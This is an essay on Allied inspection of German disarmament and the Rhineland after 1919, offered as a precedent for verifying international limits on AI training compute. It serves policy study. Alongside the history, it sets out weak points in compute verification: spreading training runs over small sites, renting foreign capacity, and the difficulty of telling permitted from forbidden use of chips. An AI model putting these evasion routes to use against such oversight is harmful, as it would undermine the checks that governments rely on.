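# Allied arms inspection in Germany and the Rhineland, 1920–1936, as a precedent for on-site inspection of AI compute limits

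## What was checked in Germany, and what would be checked under an AI compute limit?

Between 1920 and 1927, Allied officers of the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control (the Control Commission) inspected barracks, arms depots and factories across Germany. They checked that Germany was disarming as required by the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace treaty that followed the First World War. The Allies cited the officers' 1924 findings as grounds for keeping troops around Cologne a year longer than planned.

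Researchers propose inspecting the data centres where companies train the most capable AI systems, to check compliance with an international limit on that training. Inspectors would face much the same questions as the Allies did in Germany about where they may go, what they can recognise on site, and what happens if they find a violation.

The German case is unusually good evidence on these points because historians later saw Germany's own files. In *Disarmament in Perspective*, a history written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Burns and Urquidi (1968) could compare the inspectors' reports with research on German documents captured after the Second World War, though they warn that this research was still incomplete.

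### Disarmament across the whole country

The treaty's military terms, set out in Harvard Law School Library's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), applied to all of Germany. The army could have at most 100,000 men, including no more than 4,000 officers, and could be used only to keep order and guard the frontiers. Germany had to dissolve its General Staff, the corps of officers that planned its wars, and end conscription. Privates had to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five. An army with such long terms of service cannot quickly build a large reserve, as it could by training men for a year and sending them home.

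Germany could no longer make or import tanks, armoured cars or poison gas. It could produce other arms only in factories the Allies had approved, and had to close the rest of its arms works within three months. In practice the Allies pressed Germany to convert those plants to civilian production, and the two sides argued for years over whether the conversion had gone far enough.

The treaty set quotas for ordinary weapons. *The Cologne Zone* (1924), an article in New Zealand's *Nelson Evening Mail*, listed them as 84,000 rifles, 18,000 carbines, 1,926 machine guns, 204 field guns and 84 howitzers, plus trench mortars. Germany could also keep a navy of 15,000 men but no air force, and separate naval and air commissions checked those terms.

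Article 205 of the treaty allowed the inspectors, who were based in Berlin, to travel to any point in Germany. But under Article 203, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, they supervised only the clauses that had a deadline. Burns and Urquidi, drawing on official sources, count twenty-three deadlines, which covered only about half of the military conditions. The permanent bans, such as those on tanks and arms exports, had no deadline, and the treaty left it unclear who would check them. Presumably the League of Nations eventually would.

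The drafters also seem to have expected inspection to end quickly, though the Control Commission stayed for seven years. Burns and Urquidi infer that the inspectors were meant to leave by 31 March 1920, less than three months after the treaty took effect.

### The demilitarised zone

Separate rules applied to the Rhineland, where the demilitarised zone covered all German land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide east of it. Articles 42 and 43 barred Germany from keeping fortifications, stationing or assembling troops, even briefly, or holding manoeuvres in the zone. Article 44 classed any violation as a hostile act against the powers that had signed the treaty.

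The U.S. State Department's *Chapter IV.—Fortifications (Art. 180)* shows that Article 180 set two timetables for existing forts. Outside Allied-occupied land, Germany had two months to disarm them and four more to dismantle them. Inside it, the Allied High Command set the deadlines. The Control Commission had a branch for fortifications, so this was one point where the inspectors' work and the zone overlapped.

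The zone had no end date. It was a compromise, because France had wanted to detach the left bank of the Rhine from Germany, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*. The Allies sometimes applied the rules very literally. In October 1924 they decided to inform Germany that having army musicians in the zone was a violation. In 1929 they were still negotiating over the zone's railways, and Germany agreed to cut some lines to a single track and to shorten or remove 13 ramps.

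### The occupied zones

Allied troops also held part of the Rhineland themselves. They occupied the land west of the river and several bridgeheads on the east bank as a "guarantee for the execution of the present Treaty", in the words of Article 428. The article set a term of fifteen years, and Article 429 divided the withdrawal into stages, on condition that Germany faithfully carried out the treaty:

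- The Cologne zone, in the north, was due for evacuation after five years. British and Belgian troops held it.
- The Coblenz zone, in the middle, was due after ten years. American and French troops held it at first, and later the French alone.
- The Mainz zone, in the south, was due after fifteen years. French troops held it.

*The Occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War*, from German History in Documents and Images, maps the three zones. It also shows the Ruhr, the industrial district that French and Belgian troops occupied in a separate operation from 1923 to 1925 over unpaid reparations.

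The U.S. State Department's *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)* lists the remaining conditions. The Allies could delay the final withdrawal if they thought the guarantees against German aggression were insufficient. They could send troops back if Germany refused to pay reparations, and they had to leave early if Germany complied with the whole treaty. So the occupation was meant to enforce all of the treaty, including disarmament.

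The inspectors worked throughout Germany, although the best-known consequence of their reports fell in the Rhineland. The Rhineland was mainly territory the Allies could refuse to evacuate. This made it easier to penalise Germany for a bad report in 1925, because the Allies only had to leave their troops where they already were instead of sending an army.

### From the inspectors to the governments

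The inspectors could report violations but not punish them. Burns and Urquidi describe three levels of authority. The Control Commission worked in the field. Above it, the Allied ambassadors in Paris met weekly as the Conference of Ambassadors to oversee how Germany was carrying out the treaty. The heads of the Allied governments, meeting as the Supreme Council, made the major decisions. A military committee under Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French general who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, advised the ambassadors and often disagreed with the officers in the field.

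A meeting of the Supreme Council at Boulogne in June 1920 shows how much could change between a report and a decision. Germany was late in disarming, and nobody disputed that. The question was why. The Control Commission had three branches, for troops, armaments and fortifications, and their presidents gave three different answers:

- The armaments branch could find hardly any definite violation and blamed the delays on disorder inside Germany.
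- The troops branch thought the German government had made an effort.
- The fortifications branch saw passive obstruction that gave way only under pressure.

Foch's committee had drafted a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith". David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, would not accept the phrase while the experts disagreed, and the governments settled on "lack of goodwill". The wording mattered because sanctions were a response to a government that refused to comply, not to one that was unable to and needed more time.

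The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 1920 | The treaty takes effect |
| 10 January 1925 | The Cologne zone is due for evacuation, but Allied troops stay |
| 31 January 1926 | The last Allied troops leave the Cologne zone |
| 31 January 1927 | The Control Commission withdraws from Germany |
| 30 June 1930 | The last Allied troops leave the Rhineland, more than four years early |
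| 7 March 1936 | German troops enter the demilitarised zone |

### What a compute limit would forbid

Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which computers process vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Training runs use specialised AI chips, which developers link by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that supply power and cooling. "Compute" is the usual name for the chips' processing power.

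The standard measure of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives an estimate of the total. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that peak perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

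A compute limit forbids training runs or chip clusters above a stated size, or requires permission for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft originated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds. Training above 10²² FLOP would require monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For post-training (further training of an existing model), the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP several years ago, so the treaty would ban training at the frontier rather than cap future growth.

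The draft also covers any cluster with the capacity of 16 H100s. On the same assumptions, such a cluster would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

As of December 2026, no international compute limit is in force. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear under what conditions governments should relax one. The Versailles treaty had a timetable for ending the occupation but none for ending the disarmament.

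### Why regulators look at compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to an AI system, because it is physical. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. A cluster of AI chips takes up space and draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders have some chance of detecting it. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can withhold an algorithm that is already public. Chips and their operations can also be counted, so a rule can set a numerical threshold.

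The scale of frontier AI training would also help inspectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) put the clusters then used for frontier models at thousands to tens of thousands of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) estimates that the compute used to train frontier models had doubled about every six months for a decade, which works out to roughly a millionfold increase. According to the same brief, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. An inspectorate trying to count the world's chips would therefore have few factories to watch.

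In September 1922 the Allies were still asking for figures on the arms Germany had possessed at the end of the war. The treaty had taken effect almost seven months after it was signed, and in that gap, according to Burns and Urquidi, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. Inspectors of AI compute could start from manufacturers' records, at least for new chips. Chips that have already been sold and shipped would be harder to account for, as those weapons were.

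The case for compute also has weak points. The size of a training run is only a rough measure of how dangerous the resulting model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two trends that add to the problem. Algorithms keep improving, so developers can get the same capability from fewer FLOP, and a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable models. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, each of which might hold only about 5,000 chips and look unremarkable. For this reason among others, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. The UN board adds that a developer can rent capacity in another country.

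Inspectors would also learn less from counting under a compute limit on training runs than they did in Germany. Much of the German disarmament restricted what the country could possess, so an inspector who found 90,000 rifles in the army's depots had found a violation. A limit on training runs mostly restricts how chips are used. An inspector who counted ten thousand chips in a data centre would still not know whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one.

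German factories are the closer parallel to AI compute. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder, and the Control Commission had to rule on which machines made sporting rifles and which made military ones. General Francis Bingham, who led its armaments branch, recalled that it did so even though the machinery for the two was "practically the same".

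## What could the Allied inspectors enter, and what happened when Germany refused?

The inspectors had a right of access "anytime, anywhere" in Germany, and Germany had no right to refuse, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a UN study of how victors have controlled the arms of defeated states. But they needed German help at almost every step of a visit. When they didn't get it, they could only complain to their governments, which then had to decide whether to threaten Germany. The governments made several threats between 1920 and 1924, some much more effective than others.

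### Powers under the treaty

Articles 203 to 210, which the U.S. State Department reprints with notes, set out the inspectors' powers. The Control Commission could:

- receive declarations of where Germany kept its munitions, how it had armed its remaining forts, and where its arms factories were and how they operated
- demand any information or documents it thought necessary, including laws and administrative regulations
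- take delivery of surplus arms at places it chose
- supervise the work of destroying them

The naval and air commissions had matching powers, some of them very intrusive. Naval inspectors could ask for the designs of German warships and for models of guns, torpedoes and mines. Air inspectors could demand a list of everyone in the German air services and of every establishment working for aviation.

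Germany had to do the disarming itself, supplying the labour and materials to destroy its weapons. Tanner contrasts this with Iraq after 1991, where UN inspectors carried out the disarmament measures. Germany also paid for the inspectors, and the Control Commission alone cost it about 21.8 million gold marks. Burns and Urquidi call the name "Control Commission" something of a misnomer in English. The French word *contrôle* means checking or auditing, which is closer to what the officers did.

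The rule that inspectors supervised only clauses with a deadline caused trouble almost at once. Article 173 required Germany to abolish conscription but gave no date, so the Allies had a weak legal case when they complained in early 1920 that Germany had not yet done so. Article 177 barred veterans' societies, shooting clubs and other associations from "military matters", but it also had no deadline and left open whether such groups could do police work. Germany was full of armed associations, many of them formed in 1919 before the treaty took effect, and the government described some of them as temporary police. The Allies had to write extra rules at Boulogne and then at Spa, in Belgium, in the summer of 1920. Because the treaty was so unclear, they based most of their later complaints about these groups on breaches of the new rules.

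The German government also argued that the inspectors' right to visit a private factory as often as they liked did not allow them to station officers there permanently. This reading had some basis, since Article 205 mentions only proceeding to a place. According to Tanner, Marshal Foch rejected it, and the Control Commission posted eight officers to Essen, the home of the arms manufacturer Krupp. Germany challenged the arrangement repeatedly, without success.

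### Staff and informers

General Charles Nollet, the French officer who headed the Control Commission, counted 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men under him, but a review of Shuster's *German Disarmament after World War I* (2006) gives a peak of more than 1,200 personnel. The air commission started with another 258 officers but had 70 left by August 1921.

General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the troops branch, thought this was far too few, and Burns and Urquidi agree with him. According to Tanner, the Control Commission made 33,381 visits in thirty-nine and a half months of active inspection, or about 845 a month. That is only two or three a month for each of Nollet's officers, but officers may have travelled in groups, and between visits they had to check declarations, take delivery of weapons and watch them being destroyed at hundreds of depots.

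France had the most influence on the Control Commission. The United States never sent inspectors, because the Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and French officers took the places meant for Americans. This gave France four of the nine votes on the commission's council. Britain had two, and Italy, Belgium and Japan had one each. In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors changed the voting rule from a majority to unanimity, which gave the British a veto. Tanner thinks the change slowed the inspectors down considerably, although the Ruhr crisis that year stopped nearly all their visits anyway.

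The inspectors also paid for information. If arms were found, the armaments branch could pay the informer up to 2.5 per cent of their value, to a maximum of 10,000 marks. The money came from funds that the German government had advanced. Tanner reports the Control Commission's claim that 20 million denunciations gave it a nearly perfect information system. That number is hard to believe in a country of roughly 60 million people, but the scheme did give the inspectors a source that the German authorities did not control. Tanner also thinks the payments damaged relations on site.

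### How Germany blocked a visit

The treaty required Germany to attach a representative to each Allied commission. The German government set up its own Peace Commissions, whose liaison officers were supposed to put the inspectors in touch with the sites they wanted to see. These officers could delay a visit, according to Burns and Urquidi.

An inspector who wanted to see a barracks or factory needed his liaison officer to come with him. Sometimes the officer failed to appear or suddenly disappeared, which gave the German in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. At other times the officer warned that people would attack the inspectors if they went, and the visit had to wait. When inspectors asked about something awkward, the officer might reply that he needed permission from a higher authority.

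This was hard to punish because none of it amounted to an open refusal, and any single excuse might have been true. But even a short delay could ruin an inspection if the evidence was a stack of rifles that somebody could load onto a lorry.

German cooperation with the naval commission varied from month to month. In May 1920 the commission reported that the German liaison officers were creating "obstacles and unpleasantness at every turn", and it believed they were helping to hide war material. In June their attitude seemed to have improved. By January 1921 the commission was complaining of "continuous and increasing obstruction", and the destruction of war material had almost stopped again.

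Some Germans attacked the inspectors. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt on 24 October 1922 and at Passau on 22 November, and Germany paid a fine of £50,000. *Disarming Germany* (Patea & Waverley Press, 1925), a New Zealand newspaper article, quotes Morgan recalling narrow escapes from revolver shots, stones thrown at inspectors by the men of one barracks, and a drenching in hot soup at another. When two Allied officers came to inspect the police at Stettin, the police threw them down the barracks steps.

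General Bingham of the armaments branch, unlike Morgan, thought the work as a whole had gone smoothly, and he gave the Germans some of the credit. He treated Ingolstadt and Passau as exceptions. The two men's jobs may explain part of the difference. Morgan's branch checked on soldiers and police, and his worst stories come from barracks, while Bingham's dealt with arms and the factories that made them. Morgan was also much more hostile to Germany, so his account needs some caution.

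Germany could also let the inspectors in and then dispute the purpose of the equipment they found. According to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, the government insisted that flamethrowers were for controlling insects and range finders for measuring the height of clouds. The article cites a 1944 study which concluded that inspectors cannot disarm a country without its government's cooperation, and that their greatest difficulty after 1918 had been getting reliable data.

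The German government also tried to bypass the inspectors by dealing directly with the Conference of Ambassadors. The Allies stopped this in 1922.

### Bad faith or inability?

The Allies had begun arguing over why Germany was late two months before Boulogne, at San Remo in Italy in April 1920. Francesco Nitti, the Italian prime minister, told his colleagues that they could accuse the German government of bad faith or recognise that it faced real difficulties. He and Lloyd George mostly believed the difficulties were real, but Alexandre Millerand, the French premier, did not. Millerand said the Germans had "constantly told lies and cheated and haggled" before and after the war, and that another conversation with them would lead nowhere.

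Burns and Urquidi spell out how much followed from each answer:

| | British view | French view |
|---|---|---|
| Why Germany was late | It was trying to comply but could not yet | It could comply but did not want to |
| What the violations meant | Temporary delays | An attempt to preserve military power |
| Whether to allow more time | Yes, so that the government could gain control | No, because Germany could comply at once |
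| How to respond | Diplomatic pressure and direct talks | Occupation of more German territory |

The Italians usually sided with Britain and the Belgians with France. Each position made sense given its starting assumption. Inspectors could establish that a depot still held too many rifles, but not which assumption was right.

There was good evidence that Germany had real difficulty disarming. In March 1920, riots in the Ruhr and an attempted military coup (the Kapp Putsch) temporarily halted disarmament. Strikes interrupted the scrapping of warships, a coal shortage delayed their delivery, and Germany had few machines that could cut up the largest guns. The national government also did not always control the German states. In July 1920, according to the newspaper report *Spa Conference*, the governments of Bavaria and Württemberg telegraphed Berlin that they would not permit the disarming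 of the civil guard and the military police under any conditions.

There was also good evidence for the French view. The liaison officers worked for German state bodies, and Tanner believes the government was deliberately stalling in the hope that the Allies would soften the terms. The captured German files show that the army persistently tried to evade the treaty. In September 1922 General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army command, wrote that the government must not have even official knowledge of the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union. The leading ministers still seem to have known of them in general terms.

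So both sides may have been partly right, because the German government and military did not always want the same thing. Bingham came close to this view in June 1920, when he thought the government and the public were anxious to disarm quickly but some of the military would "snatch at any interpretation" of a clause that let them keep more weapons. If so, threatening the government was a rather indirect way of reaching the people hiding the arms, and much would depend on whether ministers could make the army obey.

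The British had a second reason to resist French proposals. France wanted troops on German soil for its own security, regardless of how far Germany had disarmed, and the British suspected the French of using German violations as a pretext to weaken Germany further.

### The first threats, 1920–1921

France imposed the first penalty before the Allies had agreed on any. In the spring of 1920, Germany sent troops into the demilitarised zone to put down the Ruhr rising, in breach of Article 43. On 6 April the French occupied Frankfurt, Darmstadt and three smaller towns. Belgium supported the occupation, while Britain and Italy dissociated themselves from it.

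This occupation was a reprisal for troops in the zone and had nothing to do with access for inspectors. Its clearest effect was on the Allies. Lloyd George wanted to restrain France, so he insisted on discussing Germany at San Remo, and he got the others to agree to meet the German leaders in person. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1920), the Allies jointly threatened to occupy more territory if necessary but promised not to "insist on too literal an interpretation" of the treaty.

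At Spa, in July 1920, the Allies tied a threat to specific disarmament terms. They wanted to know when Germany would cut its army to 100,000 men. Seeckt offered October 1921, fifteen months away, but Foch's committee wanted it done by 1 September 1920, in less than two months. Lloyd George thought the September deadline was impossible, and argued that the public would not support strong measures against Germany for missing it. He proposed 150,000 men by 1 October and 100,000 by 1 January 1921, and the others accepted.

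In return for the extra time, Germany had to disarm the security police and civil guards at once, order civilians to hand in their weapons, abolish conscription by law, surrender its surplus arms and carry out the remaining naval and air clauses. If it failed, the Allies could occupy the Ruhr or some other area. The German delegates signed under protest on 9 July, after telephoning cabinet members in Berlin. The headline on the Associated Press dispatch *Germans Sign Terms of Allies Under Protest* attributed their signing to Allied threats.

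The Spa terms had some effect. Germany passed a law on civilian weapons on 7 August and one abolishing conscription on 21 August. On 30 December Foch's committee, which was unlikely to favor Germany, reported that the army was down to 100,000 men. Seeckt had asked for fifteen months to make the cut, but it took less than six.

But Germany had still not met many other terms by 1 January 1921, and the Allies did not carry out their threat. When they met in Paris later that month, Britain and France nearly quarrelled openly, and the Allies gave Germany more time. Lloyd George kept direct mention of the Ruhr out of the official note. The Allies agreed to leak the threat to the press instead, so that the Germans would hear of it without formally receiving it.

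Just over a month later, on 2 March 1921, Lloyd George accepted an occupation over a different issue, Germany's default on reparations. On 8 March Allied troops occupied Düsseldorf, Duisburg and Ruhrort, on the edge of the Ruhr. The occupation seems to have done little for disarmament. Many of the violations that Foch's committee had listed in December were still unresolved that spring, although two months is a short time to judge by.

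The London Ultimatum followed on 5 May. This time the Allies officially and jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany immediately accepted their demands on reparations and disarmament. Germany accepted. Tanner believes the ultimatum contributed greatly to German compliance. Burns and Urquidi summarise two reports by Foch's committee that allow a rough check of this claim.

| Requirement | 30 December 1920 | 13 August 1921 |
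|---|---|---|
| Army of 100,000 men | Met | Met |
| Destruction of surplus arms | Proceeding "normally", but incomplete | Complete |
| Military schools | Not yet suppressed | Closed or transformed |
| Information on explosives | Not delivered | Delivered |
| Fortifications in the demilitarised zone | Not yet disarmed | Destroyed |
| Police | About two-thirds of the security police's arms surrendered | Police still too numerous and too military |
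| Armed associations | Resisting, especially in Bavaria and East Prussia | Some still active |
| Conversion of arms factories | No finding in the summary | Delayed "under various pretexts" |

Germany did a lot in those eight months, but not all of it was because of the ultimatum. The army had already reached its limit, and the destruction of surplus arms was under way and might have finished in 1921 anyway. The ultimatum is more likely to have made a difference on the schools, the information on explosives and the fortifications, where Germany was still holding out in December but had complied by August. But the reports don't show how much of that compliance came before 5 May.

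The demands Germany had not met were harder to carry out than those it had. The government could close a school or hand over documents by giving an order. To reduce the police or break up armed associations, it had to confront its own states and a large part of the public at a time when it feared revolution. Converting factories put people out of work. A threat to occupy the Ruhr made refusal riskier but did not make these steps easier. This fits the British view of Germany fairly well, though a government that wanted to keep a hidden reserve of trained men would have delayed on much the same demands.

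### The Ruhr occupation

By the summer of 1922 the Allies were ready to offer Germany something. They had already dissolved the air commission that spring and replaced it with a small Committee of Guarantee, which needed German permission for most of its inspections. On 29 September they offered to do the same for the army and navy if Germany met five remaining demands:

- reorganise the police
- finish converting the arms factories
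- surrender the remaining surplus arms
- hand over figures on the weapons it had held at the armistice
- pass adequate laws against conscription and the arms trade

Germany replied that it had largely fulfilled the treaty and that any further supervision was the League of Nations' responsibility under Article 213, which provided for League investigations after the inspectors left. The two sides were still negotiating when French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr in January 1923.

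The Allies had threatened since 1920 to occupy the Ruhr over disarmament, but France and Belgium did so in 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The German government responded with passive resistance, which included refusing to take part in any inspection with French or Belgian officers. Three inspections went ahead that year without those officers. The British then decided not to continue without their colleagues, and inspection stopped for the rest of the year.

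The occupation of the Ruhr badly damaged inspection. France and Belgium supplied many of the inspectors, so Germans now saw the same uniforms on the occupying troops and on the arms inspectors at their factories. Visits also depended on German liaison officers, so the government could stop them by withdrawing its cooperation. It had little left to lose by doing so. While the occupation was only a threat, Germany could hope to avoid it by disarming. But once French troops had entered over reparations, letting inspectors into a barracks would not make the troops leave.

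At San Remo, Nitti had already objected to occupying more territory as a reprisal for unpaid economic debts, calling this "an extension of the treaty". Britain kept out of the Ruhr operation, so the Allies also lost the united front that had backed the London Ultimatum. Tanner concludes that the Allies were wrong to assume that military force would improve German compliance on arms.

Still, a penalty over reparations did not always stop inspection, which had continued after troops entered Düsseldorf in March 1921. The Ruhr was a far larger and more valuable area, and the German government organised national resistance to its occupation. Inspection stayed suspended even after Gustav Stresemann's government gave up passive resistance in late 1923. Regular visits did not resume until September 1924, and for most of that time the obstacle was the older German argument that the Control Commission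 had finished its job.

### The ultimatum of May 1924

Under Allied pressure, Germany allowed visits on 10 and 12 January 1924, and the inspectors met with some violence. The German government had agreed to the visits assuming they would be the last. The Allies would not accept that, and the two sides exchanged notes over the following months. Germany offered a final check on the five demands of September 1922 if a new and weaker body carried it out. The Allies agreed to check only the five demands, but insisted on using the Control Commission and refused to promise that it would then leave.

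On 28 May the Conference of Ambassadors gave Germany thirty days to accept. TIME called the note a "virtual ultimatum" and reported that the Conference demanded a general inspection lasting three or four months. If Germany refused, the Allies would "demand the strict application of the treaty", a much vaguer threat than the one in 1921.

Germany accepted on 30 June, the last day, but the ultimatum may not have been the only reason. Raymond Poincaré, whose government had occupied the Ruhr, had lost the French elections in May, and Édouard Herriot replaced him on 14 June. Herriot went to England to see Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, and on 24 June they issued a conciliatory statement promising to withdraw the inspectors and hand over to the League as soon as Germany had met the five demands. The Allies and Germany were also close to agreeing on the Dawes Plan, a new schedule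 for reparations payments.

Germany agreed six days after the promise and more than four weeks after the threat, which suggests that the promise mattered, perhaps more than the threat. The deadline may still have helped, since months of notes without one had achieved nothing. The threat, the new French government, the promise and the Dawes Plan all came within a few weeks, so nobody can say with much confidence which of them changed the German government's mind.

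The agreement also left the main dispute unresolved. The German government accepted the general inspection expecting that the Control Commission would then leave. The Allies replied that its departure would depend on what the inspectors found.

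## What did the inspectors find, and what did they miss?

The inspectors found most of the ways Germany broke the treaty at home. But they never learned how many weapons the army had hidden, and they saw almost nothing of the work it had moved abroad. Whether that counts as success depends a good deal on which violations you think mattered.

### The general inspection of 1924

The general inspection ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925. Burns and Urquidi report almost 800 visits in the first six weeks. German officials counted 1,800 by 26 December, according to *Cologne Zone*, a set of cables in the *Nelson Evening Mail*. Tanner gives more than 2,000 for the whole period. These figures are compatible. The inspectors made about 130 visits a week at first, about 100 a week later in the autumn, and fewer after Christmas. Even the early pace was below the Control Commission's long-run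 average of about 845 visits a month, or 195 a week, perhaps because the officers now spent more of their time on files.

There were few serious incidents this time. Opposition was mostly passive and was strongest in the defence ministry and among the patriotic associations.

Inspectors can count the rifles in a depot, but they need enlistment records to tell whether an army is training more men than it admits. General Walch, who had succeeded Nollet as head of the Control Commission, described the dispute over files in a report dated 15 February 1925. *Automatic Explosion Threat* (1925), an article in New Zealand's *Shannon News*, quotes the report at length. The German authorities complained that the inspectors wanted too many files and asked them to name each document in advance, by number and date, so that German officials could check whether it existed.

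The inspectors tried two compromises. They offered to name one document and only confirm that it existed, as long as the officials looked for it in front of them. The officials refused. On another occasion the inspectors identified a document exactly and received it, but they had barely started reading when the officials asked for it back.

Buildings could be just as difficult to inspect. At Potsdam on 12 December, inspectors waited eight hours to enter premises beside a cavalry barracks, although they could see war material inside. The Germans said the tenant was a private individual whom nobody could find, and hinted that forcing the door would set off an explosive. At a factory in Wittenau, Berlin, the inspectors sealed the doors of suspect buildings, but someone took the material out through the windows.

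Germans who helped the inspectors risked prosecution for high treason. The authorities brought this charge against people suspected of revealing secret depots and people who wrote newspaper articles about violations, and some received heavy sentences. The Control Commission kept the detailed annexes to its report secret, apparently to protect its informants.

Walch's officers seem to have been too quick to treat all this obstruction as strong evidence that Germany was violating the treaty. Any army has lawful secrets, such as how it would defend a frontier, and would resist showing them to officers from countries it had recently fought. A locked stable full of war material is better evidence than a withheld file, because the inspectors could see some of what the Germans were hiding in the stable.

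### Barrels, recruits and staff officers

The Control Commission considered the Wittenau factory its most important discovery of war material. According to *Germany's Rifle Stores* (1925), an article in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, the factory held 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels, 17,000 for machine-gun barrels, 10,000 finished pistol barrels and about a hundred cases of tools for making weapons. The castings could have replaced every rifle barrel once and every machine-gun barrel almost nine times in an army armed up to the treaty's limits, but they still needed boring and rifling.

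The press made the inspectors' finds sound larger than they were. In late December 1924 a Paris newspaper reported that 40,000 barrels had been counted so far at a Berlin depot, almost certainly Wittenau, and that there might be 100,000 in all. Herriot wrote of 20,000 rifles seized at Essen, according to the Auckland Star's *The Faith of Germany* (1924). A Press Association cable of 28 December put the total at "several hundred thousand rifles". If the inspectors had found that many complete rifles, they would hardly have ranked a store of unfinished barrels as their most important discovery.

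Otto Gessler, the German defence minister, denied that the country had any secret arms factory. He said that the Control Commission had already known about the weapons it claimed to have discovered, and that many were obsolete. Colonel Repington, a British military journalist who wanted the Allies to hold Germany to account, partly supported him on the scale of production. In his summary of the findings in the New Zealand Times' *German Armaments* (1925), he wrote that Germany had resumed making arms without permission, but generally in amounts within its annual allowance. He credited the main discoveries mostly to surprise visits.

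The findings about soldiers were arguably more serious than those about barrels. Young volunteers were serving illegally with army units for about two months at a time, and the army was again using some thirty military establishments that the Allies had ordered Germany to close. The inspectors also found that the army was discharging men long before their twelve-year enlistments ended. Burns and Urquidi quote the Control Commission's estimate that early discharges had reached 25 per cent of the army's strength. If the army had discharged 25,000 men every year, it would have built a reserve as large as itself in four years, which the long enlistments were meant to prevent.

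The Control Commission put the number of German effectives at 180,000 or more, against a limit of 100,000. Later estimates put the army at around 100,000 men in 1930, so the inspectors may have counted people outside the regular ranks, or they may have been wrong.

They also concluded that Germany had revived its General Staff. The army had spread the old staff's work across several offices, so no single building or letterhead revealed it, and the inspectors did not recognise the arrangement until 1923 or 1924. The most important of these offices was the *Truppenamt*, or Troop Office, which had sections for home defence, organisation, statistics and training. It also had an illegal air section, which began with three men and grew to fifteen after the French entered the Ruhr. Repington put the revived staff at 250.

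An army of 100,000 men needs somebody to plan its training and movements. Harold Gordon, a historian of the German army whom Burns and Urquidi cite, argued that the Troop Office was both legal and necessary. The inspectors could establish what the office did, but the treaty did not make clear how much planning turned an ordinary headquarters into a forbidden General Staff.

Walch reported that Germany's military situation had changed only slightly since 1922. Tanner, citing a later German study, writes that the general inspection showed Germany complying in 95 per cent of cases. Both can be right, because Germany had carried out most of the terms by 1922 and then did little about the rest. I would put little weight on the percentage, though, because a missing field bakery matters much less than a secret reserve.

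### Goods with civilian and military uses

The treaty required Germany to surrender its surplus "war material" but didn't define the term, and the Conference of Ambassadors left the definition to the Control Commission. General Morgan asked whether it covered a field kitchen, a field ambulance or a lorry. He also wondered how an inspector could tell military explosives from commercial ones, and whether a block of gun steel was already a weapon before anyone had bored and rifled it. That last question applied to the 130,000 castings at Wittenau.

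The officers ruled case by case, and some of their rulings were broad. In August 1921 Foch's committee was still complaining that Germany had not handed over all its wagons, bridging materials and field bakeries, so the Allies evidently counted at least some army catering equipment as war material.

Factories were harder to classify than finished goods. A ruling on sporting and military rifles settled what a factory was allowed to make without limiting what its machines could make. The inspectors destroyed the plants that made powder from nitrogen compounds, but Germany kept the largest chemical industry in Europe.

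A literal reading of the treaty's article on arms factories would have required the Allies to demolish large parts of German industry. According to Burns and Urquidi, Allied engineers adopted a narrower policy. They destroyed equipment with an obvious military purpose, such as shell presses, gun lathes and test sites, and let many plants convert to civilian work. They also searched for undeclared sites, and found about twice as many facilities as the German authorities had reported. By 1924 they had inspected nearly 7,000 factories, and Bingham said that 6,920 of them had complied.

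According to Morgan's account in the Patea & Waverley Press, the inspectors at Krupp destroyed thousands of gauges and tens of thousands of jigs. A jig holds a part in place and guides the cutting tool, so a factory that loses its jigs cannot quickly make identical gun parts, even if it keeps its lathes. For heavier machinery, the inspectors used the magnet on one of Krupp's own cranes to lift a ten-ton steel ball and drop it on the machines.

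Manufacturers switched machines to civilian products, or pretended to, before the inspectors could condemn them. Presses that had stamped cartridges began making kitchen utensils, and machines that had punched holes in cartridge cases began punching them in trouser buttons. A works at Spandau tried to save its fuse-making machinery by producing bath taps. Morgan admitted that the inspectors could not scrap all these machines without destroying German industry, and he thought most of them could be making arms again at very short notice. Even Bingham would not promise that the factories could never be converted back to arms production in wartime.

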